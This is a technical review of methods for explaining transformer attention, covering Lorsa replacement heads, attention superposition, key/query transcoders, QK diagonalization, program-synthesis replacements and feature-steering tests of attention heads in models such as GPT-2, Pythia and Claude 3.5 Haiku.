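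| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

The paper's main text reports that about 25% of units are spread over several heads, but the breakdown in its appendix puts the share at about half. The lower figure would be consistent with counting only units spread over three or more heads.

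The 90% threshold also affects the count. If 85% of a Lorsa head's output is attributed to one original head and 10% to another, the Lorsa head counts as spread over two, although most people would probably assign it to the first.

The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the output when original heads write in similar directions, because such changes can shift credit from one head to another. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) suggest that the heads' output spaces overlap. They measured the effective rank of layer outputs, roughly the number of directions that carry appreciable variation, and found that it was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs.

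In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the directions in the attention output were enough to recover over 99% of the loss caused by removing that output. A replacement can therefore preserve the model's predictions while reproducing the output along only about 1,600 of 4,096 directions. Its attention patterns then have even more room to vary than a count based on all 4,096 would suggest.

Oblique projection compares the outputs of heads, not their attention patterns, so it can attribute all of a Lorsa head's output to one original head even when the two attend to different tokens. The resulting breakdown gives some support to attention superposition but doesn't test whether Lorsa heads reproduce the original attention patterns.

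### The evidence for attention superposition

There is much more quantitative evidence on units spread over several heads than on heads that serve several units. Besides the Lorsa breakdown and the single-head transcoders, Jermyn and colleagues found signs of units that span layers. A single autoencoder trained on the value vectors of the heads in layers 4 and 10 needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error. If units do span layers, comparing a unit with the heads of one layer can show only part of its pattern.

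Spreading alone doesn't make the original patterns misleading. One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M predicts the word "you" by induction and draws almost equally on two original heads in layer 5, both of which also perform induction. A researcher who looked at either original head's pattern on such a text would presumably recognize the induction.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* offers a benign explanation for this kind of sharing. One head can move only as many dimensions as its OV circuit has, so several heads with the same pattern can move more together. In the second layer of the paper's four-layer model, several heads attend to the previous token and seem to read from different parts of the residual stream, although the paper calls this effect weak.

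The patterns become misleading when one head does unrelated jobs on the same tokens. Successor heads do more than one kind of job, and He and colleagues cite a constructed model in which five units share two heads. It is unclear how often a head in a real model does unrelated jobs on the same text.

### When the original pattern may mislead

He and colleagues argue for Lorsa partly because a single head's pattern may mislead under superposition. That risk would also be a reason not to treat the original patterns as the correct answer.

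Suppose an original head puts 0.5 of its attention on "(B)" to copy the answer, 0.4 on "War" to carry the topic of the question, and 0.1 on tokens with values of zero. A replacement could produce an identical output with two heads, one attending only to "(B)" and one only to "War", with values scaled to 0.5 and 0.4 of the originals. But the total variation distance from the original attention row would be 0.5 for the first new head and 0.6 for the second, so the replacement would look like a failure even though it describes the two jobs more clearly.

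This is a good objection to comparing patterns head by head, but a weaker one to comparing what each source token contributes to the layer's output, summed over heads. In this example, the contributions of "(B)" and "War" would match exactly.

However, the original head's two jobs share a softmax, so raising its score for "War" by 1 lowers its attention to "(B)" from 0.50 to 0.30. In the replacement, a separate head does each job, and a matching rise in the second head's score leaves the contribution from "(B)" unchanged. The replacement therefore doesn't capture how attention to the topic can reduce attention to the answer in the original model.

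The appendix of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a study of MLP layers, sets two requirements for a replacement. The replacement should be able to explain the behaviour on its own, and changing the replacement should have the same effect as changing the original. A replacement with separate softmaxes could match every output on ordinary text but still fail the second requirement.

Training on many texts reduces the risk. If the balance between the two jobs often varies, a replacement without competition between them will make output errors, which training will tend to correct. This correction is weak for combinations that rarely occur, and researchers often create such combinations when they intervene on a model. Superposition may well be a reason to prefer Lorsa's patterns as descriptions of separate jobs, but researchers still need to check how the original heads chose their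 tokens.

### Complete replacement models

The question matters more now that researchers use Lorsa to explain whole models. In an early attempt, He et al. replaced the attention in a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and its MLPs with transcoders. They obtained a clear graph of induction but found little else of interest, which they attributed to the model's limited abilities.

In February 2026, OpenMOSS, the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, introduced larger systems of this kind as "complete replacement models", according to the project page of its *Llamascopium*. These models have features for both attention and MLPs, while the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues replace MLPs and freeze attention. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, could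 generate graphs with both kinds of features for Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The Lorsa layers released for this model each have about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token.

A graph shows each active Lorsa head as a node, along with its z pattern. It also lists the features at the query and key positions that contribute most to the attention score, individually and in pairs. Kamath and colleagues calculate similar contributions for the original heads. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, these lists show why a Lorsa feature attends from one position to another.

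That explains Lorsa's choice, which may or may not be Qwen's. On the World War II question, a feature marking 1945 as the correct answer might top the list. If Qwen's own heads instead select the option by its position among the answers, the graph would plausibly describe a method Qwen doesn't use. An output test could miss this error because both methods produce the letter B.

Lorsa's current initialization may help keep its attention patterns close to the originals. Wang and colleagues divided Lorsa's heads into groups, one for each head in the original layer. They initialized each group with the query and key weights of its original head, and chose initial value and output directions to suit that head. This sharply reduced the number of Lorsa heads that never activate and lowered the output error. Because they made these changes together, it's unclear how much the query and key weights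 helped. In the earlier test by He and colleagues, starting from the original weights improved the FVU by only 0.1 points.

The OpenMOSS documentation strongly recommends initializing Lorsa from the original attention weights. Doing so would also change what it means for Lorsa's patterns to match the originals, because a match might only show that training had changed those weights little. If the patterns resembled the originals after a random start, training would have found them through the output alone.

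Such a start would at least make the comparison easy. The documentation's example settings for Qwen3-1.7B use 16 sets of query and key weights, as many as the original layer has query heads. If each set began as a copy of one head, researchers could compare its patterns before and after training without any rule for matching heads. (The released layers may use other settings.)

He et al. calculate a KL divergence between Lorsa's attention patterns before and after removing a feature from the input, but they don't compare Lorsa's patterns numerically with those of the original heads. Wang et al. judge their Lorsa layers by inactive heads, output error and the effect on the model's loss. The public guides to the complete replacement models give no figures for how closely attention patterns match the originals.

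## Replacements trained to match attention patterns

Training a replacement to match attention's output does not determine where the replacement attends, so some researchers have included the attention pattern in the loss. Their features only have to predict the pattern and do not model the OV circuit. Two projects have trained features this way, and their results appear at first to conflict. The earlier one closely reproduced the patterns of three GPT-2 layers with fewer than about 20 active features on each of the query and key sides. The later one could not reproduce patterns faithfully with a similarly small number.

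### Key and query transcoders

The approach began in 2024 with two sparse dictionaries for the QK circuit of GPT-2 Small, which Lee and colleagues list as prior work by Wynroe and Sharkey. One dictionary takes the layer's normalised input and predicts the queries of all 12 heads together, a vector of 12 × 64 = 768 numbers. The other predicts the keys. Both are transcoders, since they predict queries and keys rather than reconstruct their input.

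The obvious way to train them would be to minimise the squared error of the queries and keys. But the residual stream also carries information meant for other layers, and unless a head's weights happen to cancel it, this information turns up in the queries and keys without affecting where the head attends. A dictionary trained on squared error would spend features on it. The researchers therefore trained on the pattern:

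loss = KL(q̂, k̂) + KL(q, k̂) + KL(q̂, k) + sparsity penalty

Here q and k are the original queries and keys, and the hats mark the dictionaries' versions. Each KL term is the divergence between the original attention pattern and the pattern that the queries and keys in the brackets produce. (The formula omits the weights on the terms.)

KL suits this purpose because of its derivative. For forward KL, the derivative with respect to a reconstructed score is the reconstructed attention weight minus the original one. If both weights are close to zero, training will barely correct the score, even if it is off by 10.

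The second and third terms pair the reconstructed queries with the original keys and the reconstructed keys with the original queries. This prevents a dictionary from doubling every query and halving every key, which would leave the first term unchanged. More generally, Yüksel and colleagues note that one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the keys without altering any score.

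The researchers later said that training still converged without these extra terms, though more slowly and to a slightly higher error. This is plausible because the strength of a feature pair depends on the product of its query and key directions, and such transformations do not change that product.

### From features to feature pairs

To explain an attention pattern, a reader needs to know which query features respond to which key features, and in which heads, as well as what the features are. With 2,400 query features, 2,400 key features and 12 heads, there are about 69 million combinations.

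Each combination has a fixed strength, the dot product of the directions that the two features write into that head's queries and keys. Ranking combinations by strength alone could be badly misleading. Two features with a strong connection may never occur in the same text, or never in the right order. Training may even place such features close together to save space, since the interference between them does no harm. A weak connection can also matter a great deal if both features tend to be very active.

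So the researchers trained a second time, now with a mask over the combinations:

score_h(i, j) = Σ f_a(i) · m_ab M_ab · g_b(j) + bias term

The sum runs over query features a and key features b. Their activations are f and g, M holds the strengths for head h, and every mask value m starts at one. The loss is again the KL divergence from the original pattern, plus a penalty that pushes mask values to zero. The bias term combines the query dictionary's constant offset with the key features, so it accounts for tokens that a head scores highly regardless of the query. The key dictionary's offset can be left out because it adds the same amount to every score in a row, which the softmax removes.

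Between 25,000 and 51,000 combinations remained in each layer, less than 0.1% of the total. Between 80% and 95% of the features in the dictionaries were dead, meaning that they never activated, so much of the reduction came from masking features that had no effect.

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 |

On these counts, the mask removed at least 89% of the combinations between live features, which is still a large reduction. (The researchers put it at 80–90%.)

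### How close the patterns were

The researchers tested the reconstructed patterns by patching them into GPT-2 while it ran. This recovered almost all of the performance the model loses when its patterns are set to zero, measured by both cross-entropy and the KL divergence between predictions.

Zero is a weak baseline, though. The researchers say that removing a layer's attention pattern harms GPT-2 less than removing other components does, so even a mediocre pattern might barely change the loss. A comparison with each head's average pattern would have shown how much of the recovery depended on the text.

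They judged the attention patterns mostly by eye. The patterns looked accurate, with small errors where a head spreads its attention widely. Sharp attention is easier to reproduce because if one token's score exceeds all the others by 10, an error of 1 changes almost nothing. When attention is spread widely, the same error can multiply a token's weight by up to 2.7.

The dictionaries also had few active features, averaging 14 to 20 on each side, fewer in total than the best ordinary autoencoders for the same layers. When the researchers briefly tried training on squared error instead, they needed about 16,000 features per dictionary, nearly seven times as many, for patterns of similar quality. They didn't tune those runs carefully, but the gap supports the idea that much of what queries and keys contain has no bearing on attention.

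The low L0 here mostly reflects how few features were alive, though low L0 usually suggests that each feature is specific. If 14 to 20 of the 144 to 524 live features are active at a time, the average live feature fires on between 3% and 14% of tokens, which is a lot for a feature meant to represent one recognisable property.

Some dense features made sense once the mask showed their partners. One query feature was unintelligible from its top-activating texts, but one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the marker at the start of a text. The pair therefore seems to make several heads attend to the sink, which in effect switches them off. Another pair connected months with numbers that might be the day. Many others remained opaque, and the researchers warn that it is easy to read too much into top examples, probably even more so for pairs.

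### Pairing features one to one

QK diagonalization, the method of Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, has no map of combinations to mask. One encoder reads a head's queries and another reads its keys, and the first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on:

score(i, j) = Σ_f a_f(i) b_f(j)

A softmax over these sums gives the reconstructed pattern. Training minimises the squared error between this pattern and the original, and also penalises the activations of each side and their product. In later experiments, all the heads in a layer shared one set of features, with learned weights for how much each feature adds to each head's scores.

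Jermyn and colleagues wanted a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, at an L0 well below the head dimension. The L0 limit excludes a trivial solution. An ordinary head with 64-dimensional queries and keys already computes its score as a sum of 64 products, one per coordinate. Up to details of sign, treating each coordinate as a feature would reproduce the pattern perfectly with an L0 of about 64, without explaining it.

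No setup clearly met both conditions with rank-1 features, Jermyn and colleagues' term for features that contribute a single product each. Adding features didn't reduce the error at a given L0, although it normally does with autoencoders. In nearly every variant, deleting all features except around 1,000 induction features made almost no difference.

With a single head, most of the remaining features were dead. With several heads and no constraint on signs, they stayed active, but their effects cancelled out because half raised scores and half lowered them. This is odd, since training penalises activity and their activity brought no benefit.

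The induction features were usually quite readable, and they often matched something more abstract than identical tokens. Some matched surnames, others syllables beginning with C or K within words, and others words for directions. HeadVis, a tool for browsing attention heads on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, likewise describes "fuzzy" induction as ordinary induction on features instead of tokens.

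### Is rank the obstacle?

Jermyn and colleagues suggest that either a reasonable number of rank-1 features can't model how attention patterns form, or they trained the features badly. They suspected the first and moved on to higher-rank features, which compare a whole vector on the query side with a whole vector on the key side.

Induction shows why rank might matter. A head that matches any repeated word needs either a separate rank-1 feature for every word or a combination of broader rank-1 features. To single out "Carter", it might combine a feature for surnames, another for syllables starting with C, and several more. A single high-rank feature could do the matching in one step. He et al. raise the same possibility for Lorsa, whose error rose when they reduced the query and key dimensions. Kamath et al. also found a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku where one score depends on two separate matches,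 one for the name "Mary" and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

But high-rank features weaken the test. One feature of rank 64 can contain a head's entire QK circuit, so it would score perfectly with an L0 of 1. A fair comparison would therefore add up the dimensions of the active features instead of just counting the features.

The training explanation deserves more attention than it gets, because squared error on softmax outputs gives a replacement almost no signal to correct its mistake when it misses a token entirely. Suppose the original head puts 0.9 of its attention on a name and 0.1 on the sink, while the replacement puts 0.001 on the name and 0.999 on the sink. The derivative of forward KL with respect to the name's score is −0.899, which pushes the score up strongly. The derivative of squared error is about −0.0036, some 250 times smaller, because it is multiplied by the weight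 the replacement already gives the name.

This can't fully explain why induction features dominate. Jermyn and colleagues also tried predicting the pattern directly, without a softmax, which avoids the problem, and they report that induction features dominated in almost all their variants. A run with KL as the loss would take little effort and would show how much the choice of loss contributed.

### Reading the two results together

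The projects behind the 2024 dictionaries and QK diagonalization differ in almost everything that affects the outcome, so we can't conclude that the dictionaries succeeded where QK diagonalization failed.

| | 2024 dictionaries | QK diagonalization |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | GPT-2 Small | an Anthropic model |
| Features read | the layer's input | the head's queries and keys |
| Pairing | any query feature with any key feature | each query feature with one key feature |
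| Loss on the pattern | KL | squared error |
| Measure of success | model loss after patching | normalised pattern error |
| Result | nearly all of the loss recovered | about 0.25 not reached at low L0 |

Different measures of success can disagree about the same pattern. The 2024 work reports no normalised pattern error to compare with the figure of 0.25, so it is unknown whether its dictionaries would also miss that threshold.

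Pairing matters just as much, because it changes what L0 counts. In the 2024 dictionaries, one query feature can respond to many key features. Dividing the number of surviving combinations by the number of heads and the number of live query features gives each query feature an average of roughly 8 to 30 key-feature partners per head. Writing the same map in one-to-one form would require a separate copy of the query feature for each partner. If active features have a typical number of partners, the 14 to 20 active query features would become between 110 and 590, well above the head dimension of 64.

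If only the pairs in which both features are active are counted, then on the same assumptions between 3 and 42 pairs would contribute to a typical score. This is below 64 and might well count as sparse, so whether the same dictionaries meet the L0 condition depends on how one counts. The conversion is crude, and a trained one-to-one dictionary could probably be more compact than one made of copies. Still, it suggests that the two projects are closer than their L0 figures make them look.

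The losses may also have led training towards different features. Squared error penalises mistakes in diffuse rows lightly, but if the original puts 0.9 on an induction target and 0.1 on the sink, a replacement that puts everything on the sink has an error of 1.62. Features that fix induction errors therefore reduce squared error far more than features that improve a diffuse row, whereas KL penalises both mistakes heavily. This might partly explain why one project found almost nothing but induction and the other found names, months and sinks, although the choice of heads could also explain it.

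Both projects found that a few hundred to a thousand features accounted for the pattern, and extra capacity went unused. The 2024 researchers thought their training was probably far from optimal, and they had not tried to revive dead features, but they saw a similar number of features survive across many settings. QK circuits may therefore use only a small part of what the residual stream contains.

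### Programs and positions as replacements

The later paper *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* fits a quite different kind of replacement to attention patterns. Given examples of a head's attention, a language model writes Python programs that predict it from the text, without access to the activations of the model being explained. The programs can use tools that label parts of speech and grammar. For each head, the paper selects the program whose predictions overlap most with the head's attention, measured by intersection over union.

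The main text reports that the best programs have a mean overlap of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with three billion parameters. The appendix reports only 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. An overlap of 69% means that about 18% of the attention is in the wrong place, and an overlap of 61% means that about 24% is.

For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, a program written for another head fitted better than the head's own program. Using the best-fitting program for each head raised the mean overlap in TinyLlama from 28% to 67%. The attention patterns of many heads evidently share a general shape that a few programs capture, and in GPT-2 a substantial fraction of the best programs attend mainly to the first token.

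Programs with higher overlap did less damage when patched into the model, which suggests that pattern error can predict harm to the model. But the researchers replaced the best-fitting heads first, and in TinyLlama the first quarter of replacements did no better than deleting the heads. They take this as evidence that these heads are largely attention sinks. On question-answering tasks, programs and deletion were also nearly indistinguishable until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been replaced or deleted. The paper's claim that its programs almost completely capture the function of 30–40% of heads is therefore too strong, because many of those heads had little function that the benchmarks could detect.

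Patterns still matter in such heads, however. Giving them a program from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once 5–10% of heads had been replaced, far more than deleting them did. This is probably because heads that normally attend mostly to the sink now copy information from real words into the residual stream.

An even simpler replacement ignores the text completely. To store their fixed patterns compactly, Li and colleagues fitted each one with two lists of numbers:

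weight from i to j ∝ exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

Here α measures how attractive each position is, and ρ measures how attractive each distance is. A fit counted as good if its KL divergence from the head's average pattern was at most 0.2 nats per row. A quarter of the heads in the 124-million-parameter model had enough good fits. In those heads, the average pattern is also fairly close to the pattern on any given text.

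A feature dictionary could get a fairly good pattern score by learning only token positions. This concern is greatest for layer 2 of the 2024 dictionaries, because the heads that Li and colleagues selected were concentrated in earlier layers. One could check this by calculating how much of each feature's activity depends only on its token's position in the text.

### Sparse pairs without training on the pattern

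Several recent methods look for query and key features in the original weights, so they don't need a pattern loss. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts ordered by strength, already does this for a single head:

score(i, j) = Σ_m σ_m (x_i · u_m)(x_j · v_m)

The x's are the layer's inputs, u and v are directions on the query and key sides, and σ is the strength of each term. This has the same one-to-one form as QK diagonalization, with as many terms as the head has dimensions.

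*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examined how many of these terms matter for particular pairs of tokens. It studied heads in Pythia that belong to a known circuit, which supplies the final name in sentences such as one where Simon and Andrew are together and Simon gives something to Andrew. These heads' preference for the relevant token generally became concentrated in fewer terms during training. In a toy model, many terms contributed unless the tokens contained a pair of features that the head responds to.

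This offers another reason why QK diagonalization was hard. One would expect a sparse account to work on hand-picked tokens in a known circuit. An average over ordinary text also includes many rows in which a head attends to no particular token, and its scores there may have no sparse description. The visible errors of the 2024 dictionaries in diffuse rows are consistent with this explanation.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* split the weight matrices themselves into pieces, then expand the query-key interaction into pairs of those pieces. *Sparse Weight Decomposition* first screens 256 pairs per head by their fixed strength, the quantity that the 2024 researchers distrusted. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calculates both the pairs' fixed strength and their strength on actual data.

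The query-key pairs in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* are some evidence that rank-1 pieces can describe attention. In one layer of its small model, a query piece that responds to certain forms of "to be" interacts with two particular key pieces. Together with one key piece, it detects "it" followed by such a verb, as in "it is". The other key piece plays a mostly overlapping role. These pieces typically span several heads, and one query piece can have more than one partner, which QK diagonalization doesn't allow. Because the method trains on the model's output while removing pieces, there is also reason to think the pieces matter to the model's computation. But the training doesn't directly reward a close match to the original attention pattern.

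Lee and colleagues go further and find query-key features from covariances, without training a dictionary or probe. There has so far been much less follow-up work on training features to match attention patterns than on these alternatives, so it is hard to say whether the difficulties of 2025 are fundamental.

### What a low pattern error shows

Features that reproduce a head's attention on new text are enough to predict where it attends, but the head may not use them. For example, a Python program that looks up grammatical labels can closely match a head's attention, even though the head has no access to those labels and can only use what is in the residual stream.

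Key and query transcoders are better suited to this test because they read the same input as the head and, because of the extra loss terms, write into the head's own query and key space. Researchers can therefore add or remove a feature and check whether the original head responds as predicted. A low error alone doesn't show which features the head uses, because several features that usually occur together may predict the pattern equally well even if only one of them affects the head.

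Sparsity doesn't guarantee readability either. The coordinates of a head are a perfect but useless code, and a dictionary with slightly fewer active features could be nearly as bad. A single error figure at a single L0 can't rule this out. A plot of pattern error against the number of pairs that contribute to a score, next to the same curve for the strongest singular vectors, would be more informative. If features need as many pairs as singular vectors for the same error, they would be worth using only if they were easier to read, which requires a separate test with human or automated raters.

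Pattern scores cannot measure how a head affects the output once it attends to a token, as two heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small illustrate. Earlier research had found that head 0 copies names to the output, while head 7 suppresses the word it attends to. In the 2024 dictionaries, both heads had the same most active feature pair. The query feature responds where a name is likely to come next, the key feature responds to names, and both heads attend to a name. Head 0 makes that name more likely and head 7 makes it less likely because their OV circuits differ.

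## Tests that intervene on features and watch the attention pattern

A replacement can reproduce an attention pattern on ordinary text without working the way the original head does. Suppose a head chooses between positions A and B, whose scores would be equal if a feature didn't add 2 to A's score. The head puts 0.88 of its attention on A and 0.12 on B. A replacement ignores the feature but has a fixed positional bias that also adds 2 to A's score. The two attention rows are identical, so the replacement gets a perfect score on every metric that compares them.

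If a researcher removes the feature, the original head's attention moves to (0.50, 0.50) while the replacement's stays at (0.88, 0.12), so the total variation distance between them rises from 0 to 0.38. Testing on additional ordinary text might have revealed the same difference, but only if the text included cases where the feature was absent and A was still in the favoured position. Some features occur together so reliably that such cases are rare, but an intervention creates them directly.

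### Making the same change in both models

The example can be turned into a general test:

1. Record the original's attention row p and the replacement's row q on the same input.
2. Choose a feature that is active at the query or at one of the keys, and subtract its contribution from the vector that both models read there.
3. Recompute both rows to get p′ and q′.
4. Compare how the two rows moved.

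For the last step, the total variation formula works on changes as well as it does on weights:

response error = ½ Σ |(p′ⱼ − pⱼ) − (q′ⱼ − qⱼ)|

This gives 0.38 in the example. Comparing only the final rows would be misleading if the replacement was inaccurate to begin with. A replacement that moved from (0.70, 0.30) to (0.50, 0.50) would match the original exactly at the end, even though its attention to A fell by 0.20 instead of 0.38.

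Because of the softmax, the same change in a score can have very different effects on the pattern. If other features had already put A ahead by 4, the feature would raise the gap to 6, and removing it would lower the weight on A only from 0.998 to 0.982. A small shift in attention therefore doesn't show that a head ignores a feature. The logarithm of the ratio between two weights is more informative here, since it changes by exactly as much as the gap between their scores, falling by 2 in both cases. But it can also change a lot for positions whose weights are too small to matter, so both measures are worth reporting.

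The intervention must change something both models share, usually the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, intervene there by setting one autoencoder feature to zero, which subtracts its activation times its direction from the residual stream. They make no other change to the forward pass. They also multiply the feature's direction by the next layer's query and key matrices, which shows how the feature should affect what a position attends to and how much attention it attracts.

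Their tests on output tokens include a control that would be useful for attention too. For each feature that seemed to promote a particular token, they also removed another feature of matched size that was active at the same position but didn't seem to promote any particular token. Removing the first feature had the larger effect on its token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Without such a control, two models might seem to respond alike only because any large enough change disturbs both.

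Frozen patterns fail the test by construction, since they can't change in response to an intervention. For Lorsa, He and colleagues have already measured how its patterns change when they remove a feature from the input. To complete the comparison, one would remove the same feature from the original layer's input. Lorsa heads have no fixed counterparts in the original layer, so one would probably compare changes in what each source token contributes to the output, summed over heads.

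### Finding the heads behind a graph edge

Kamath and colleagues ran this kind of intervention on the original heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their QK attributions, which expand an attention score into feature pairs, bias terms and error terms, list possible reasons for a head's attention. But a large model has many heads, so they first had to find the ones that mattered for a given answer.

They did this by calculating how much each head contributes to each edge in a graph of features. An edge between features in adjacent layers is the sum of a part that passes through attention, one that passes through the MLP and one that stays in the residual stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and each term is that head's "loading" on the edge. These loadings depend on the prompt, unlike the head-loading vectors of multitoken transcoders, which are the same for every text.

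The graph has to connect adjacent layers because the number of routes between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip each layer, three layers of attention already allow 13³ = 2,197 routes. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head. The drawback is that influence through the MLPs is no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt being studied.

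The bias terms in the expansion turn out to matter. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explains why with a similar expansion, which splits every query and key into its average and what is specific to the token:

score = average query × average key
+ average query × specific key
+ specific query × average key
+ specific query × specific key

The average query times a specific key picks out tokens that the head attends to regardless of the query. A specific query times a specific key picks out particular pairs of tokens. The two terms with the average key add the same amount to every score in a row, so they cancel in the softmax (ignoring position-dependent rotations of the queries and keys).

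### Steering Aunt Sally

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". As with the World War II question, the older graphs with frozen attention showed only that the model copied the name, not why it attended to that name.

The QK attributions show that the heads responsible favour names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier step in the model also has to mark "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". In the heads that do this, first-name features at the query interact with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key.

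To test this account, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with the highest loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only where those heads compute their attention scores. This left the value vectors unchanged, so the heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. After this change, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

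An attention score is linear in each key feature, so removing a feature necessarily removes exactly the terms that contain it. The experiment shows that these terms were large enough to affect how attention was divided among tokens, and that the answer depended on these heads. The change in scores would itself be a test if the replacement had its own queries and keys.

Other heads also reacted. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts attending to it and partly makes up for the loss. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect.

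Freezing the other attention patterns isolates how one set of heads responds to a feature, while letting them change also includes any compensation by the rest of the model. A replacement could pass the first version of the test and fail the second because its later heads don't compensate, or compensate too strongly. It would be best to run both versions on the replacement and the original, and to compare how much the results differ between versions in each model.

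### Moving the correct answer

On the World War II question, the heads that select the option respond to "correct answer" features at the key. Part of this response comes from the query-side bias, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query features are. The tendency is stronger when query features indicate that a multiple-choice answer is due.

Kamath and colleagues steered the "correct answer" features in three ways. They suppressed them on option B alone, on B while adding them to A, and on B while adding them to C. Each time, they steered all the tokens from one option's content up to the next option's. The model's answer changed with the steering, which they take as confirmation of the mechanism.

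It is useful to add the feature elsewhere as well as remove it. Removal shows that the heads depend on the feature on B, but almost any damage to B's key might have lowered B's score. If adding the same feature to 1776 shifts the answer there, general damage is a much less likely explanation. A replacement that selected options by their position in the list would presumably not change its selection when the feature was added elsewhere.

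The experiment does not show how the model determines which option is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's mention of that event. Error terms in the graph hide the attention step that would connect the two.

### Is a banana yellow?

The clearest report of how attention moved comes from an experiment on yes-or-no questions. Haiku says yes when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the color back to "banana" when the two fit together ("concordance heads"), and others do so when they don't ("discordance heads"). Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

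The same feature pairs affect both groups of heads in opposite directions. Yellow at the query and banana at the key raise the scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while red does the reverse.

On the yellow prompt, the researchers suppressed one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature to the query-side input of both groups. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no, even at moderate intervention strengths. The researchers don't give numbers for the attention shifts, but both groups shifted in the direction expected from the feature pairs. Scaling the output of just one of these heads also flipped an answer.

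Turning a no into a yes by steering the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning a yes into a no by steering the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that a single failure is enough to reject it. This explanation is speculative, but a replacement could have the right attention patterns on both ordinary prompts and still lack the asymmetry in steering strength.

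The same heads seem to check sums. On "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend more from 23 to the 5 than to a 6 in the same place. The query feature involved represents numbers separated by intervals of five, so here too the model appears to check a property of the answer without computing the sum. This evidence is observational, since the researchers describe no steering of the arithmetic case.

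### Scores without competition

All these explanations start from a list of the terms that make up a score, which can be a poor guide to the attention pattern. Suppose a feature pair for "this is an answer option" adds 3 to the scores of A, B and C, and a pair for "this is the correct answer" adds 2 to B alone. The scores are 3, 5 and 3, so the weights are again 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The "answer option" pair is the largest term in B's score, but removing it would not change the pattern.

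The reverse problem is harder to spot. If a pair for "this is a wrong answer" subtracted 2 from the scores of A and C and added nothing to B's, the attention pattern would be the same. But the pair wouldn't appear in the list for B, because it doesn't change B's score.

Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, and some of their examples depend on inhibition. But they acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory terms that matter, so someone has to look for them manually.

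### Removing signals until the attention drops

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by defining an explanation in terms of the attention weight itself. When a head attends strongly from one token to another, the paper's method, ACC++, looks for a small set of signals whose removal would bring that weight below a threshold.

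The method splits the head's query-key matrix into its singular vectors, and the residual stream into what each earlier component wrote there. A signal is what one component wrote along one singular vector, not a feature from a trained dictionary. The method searches for signals at the query and at the keys separately, and it removes a key signal from every position the head can attend to, not only from the one it attended to.

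Each signal i adds some amount c_ij to the score of every position j. The method ranks signals by how much they contribute to the weight on the chosen position s:

attribution of i = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) [c_is − Σⱼ c_ij pⱼ(t)] dt

Here p(t) is the attention pattern after all the scores are multiplied by t. The pattern is uniform at t = 0 and the real one at t = 1. The bracket contains what the signal adds to the chosen position's score, minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds across positions. A signal can therefore receive credit either for raising the chosen score or for lowering the others.

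In the example above, the feature "this is an answer option" gets an attribution of zero because it adds the same amount to every option's score. "This is the correct answer" gets 0.45, the entire rise in B's weight from one third to 0.79. If "this is a wrong answer" caused the rise instead, it would also get 0.45, even though it adds nothing to B's score.

ACC++ then removes signals in order of attribution, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the attention weight falls below 2.5/n, where n is the number of positions available. For 40 positions, the threshold is 0.0625, or two and a half times an equal share. Franco and colleagues chose 2.5 because the distribution of attention weights had a bend near that value in all three models they studied. They say it is unclear how well this choice would work in other settings.

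The formula needs only a table of what each signal adds to each score, so it could probably rank the feature pairs of Kamath and colleagues. It would also be a sensible way to choose which features to remove when comparing an original with a replacement, since removing a random feature will usually change neither attention pattern.

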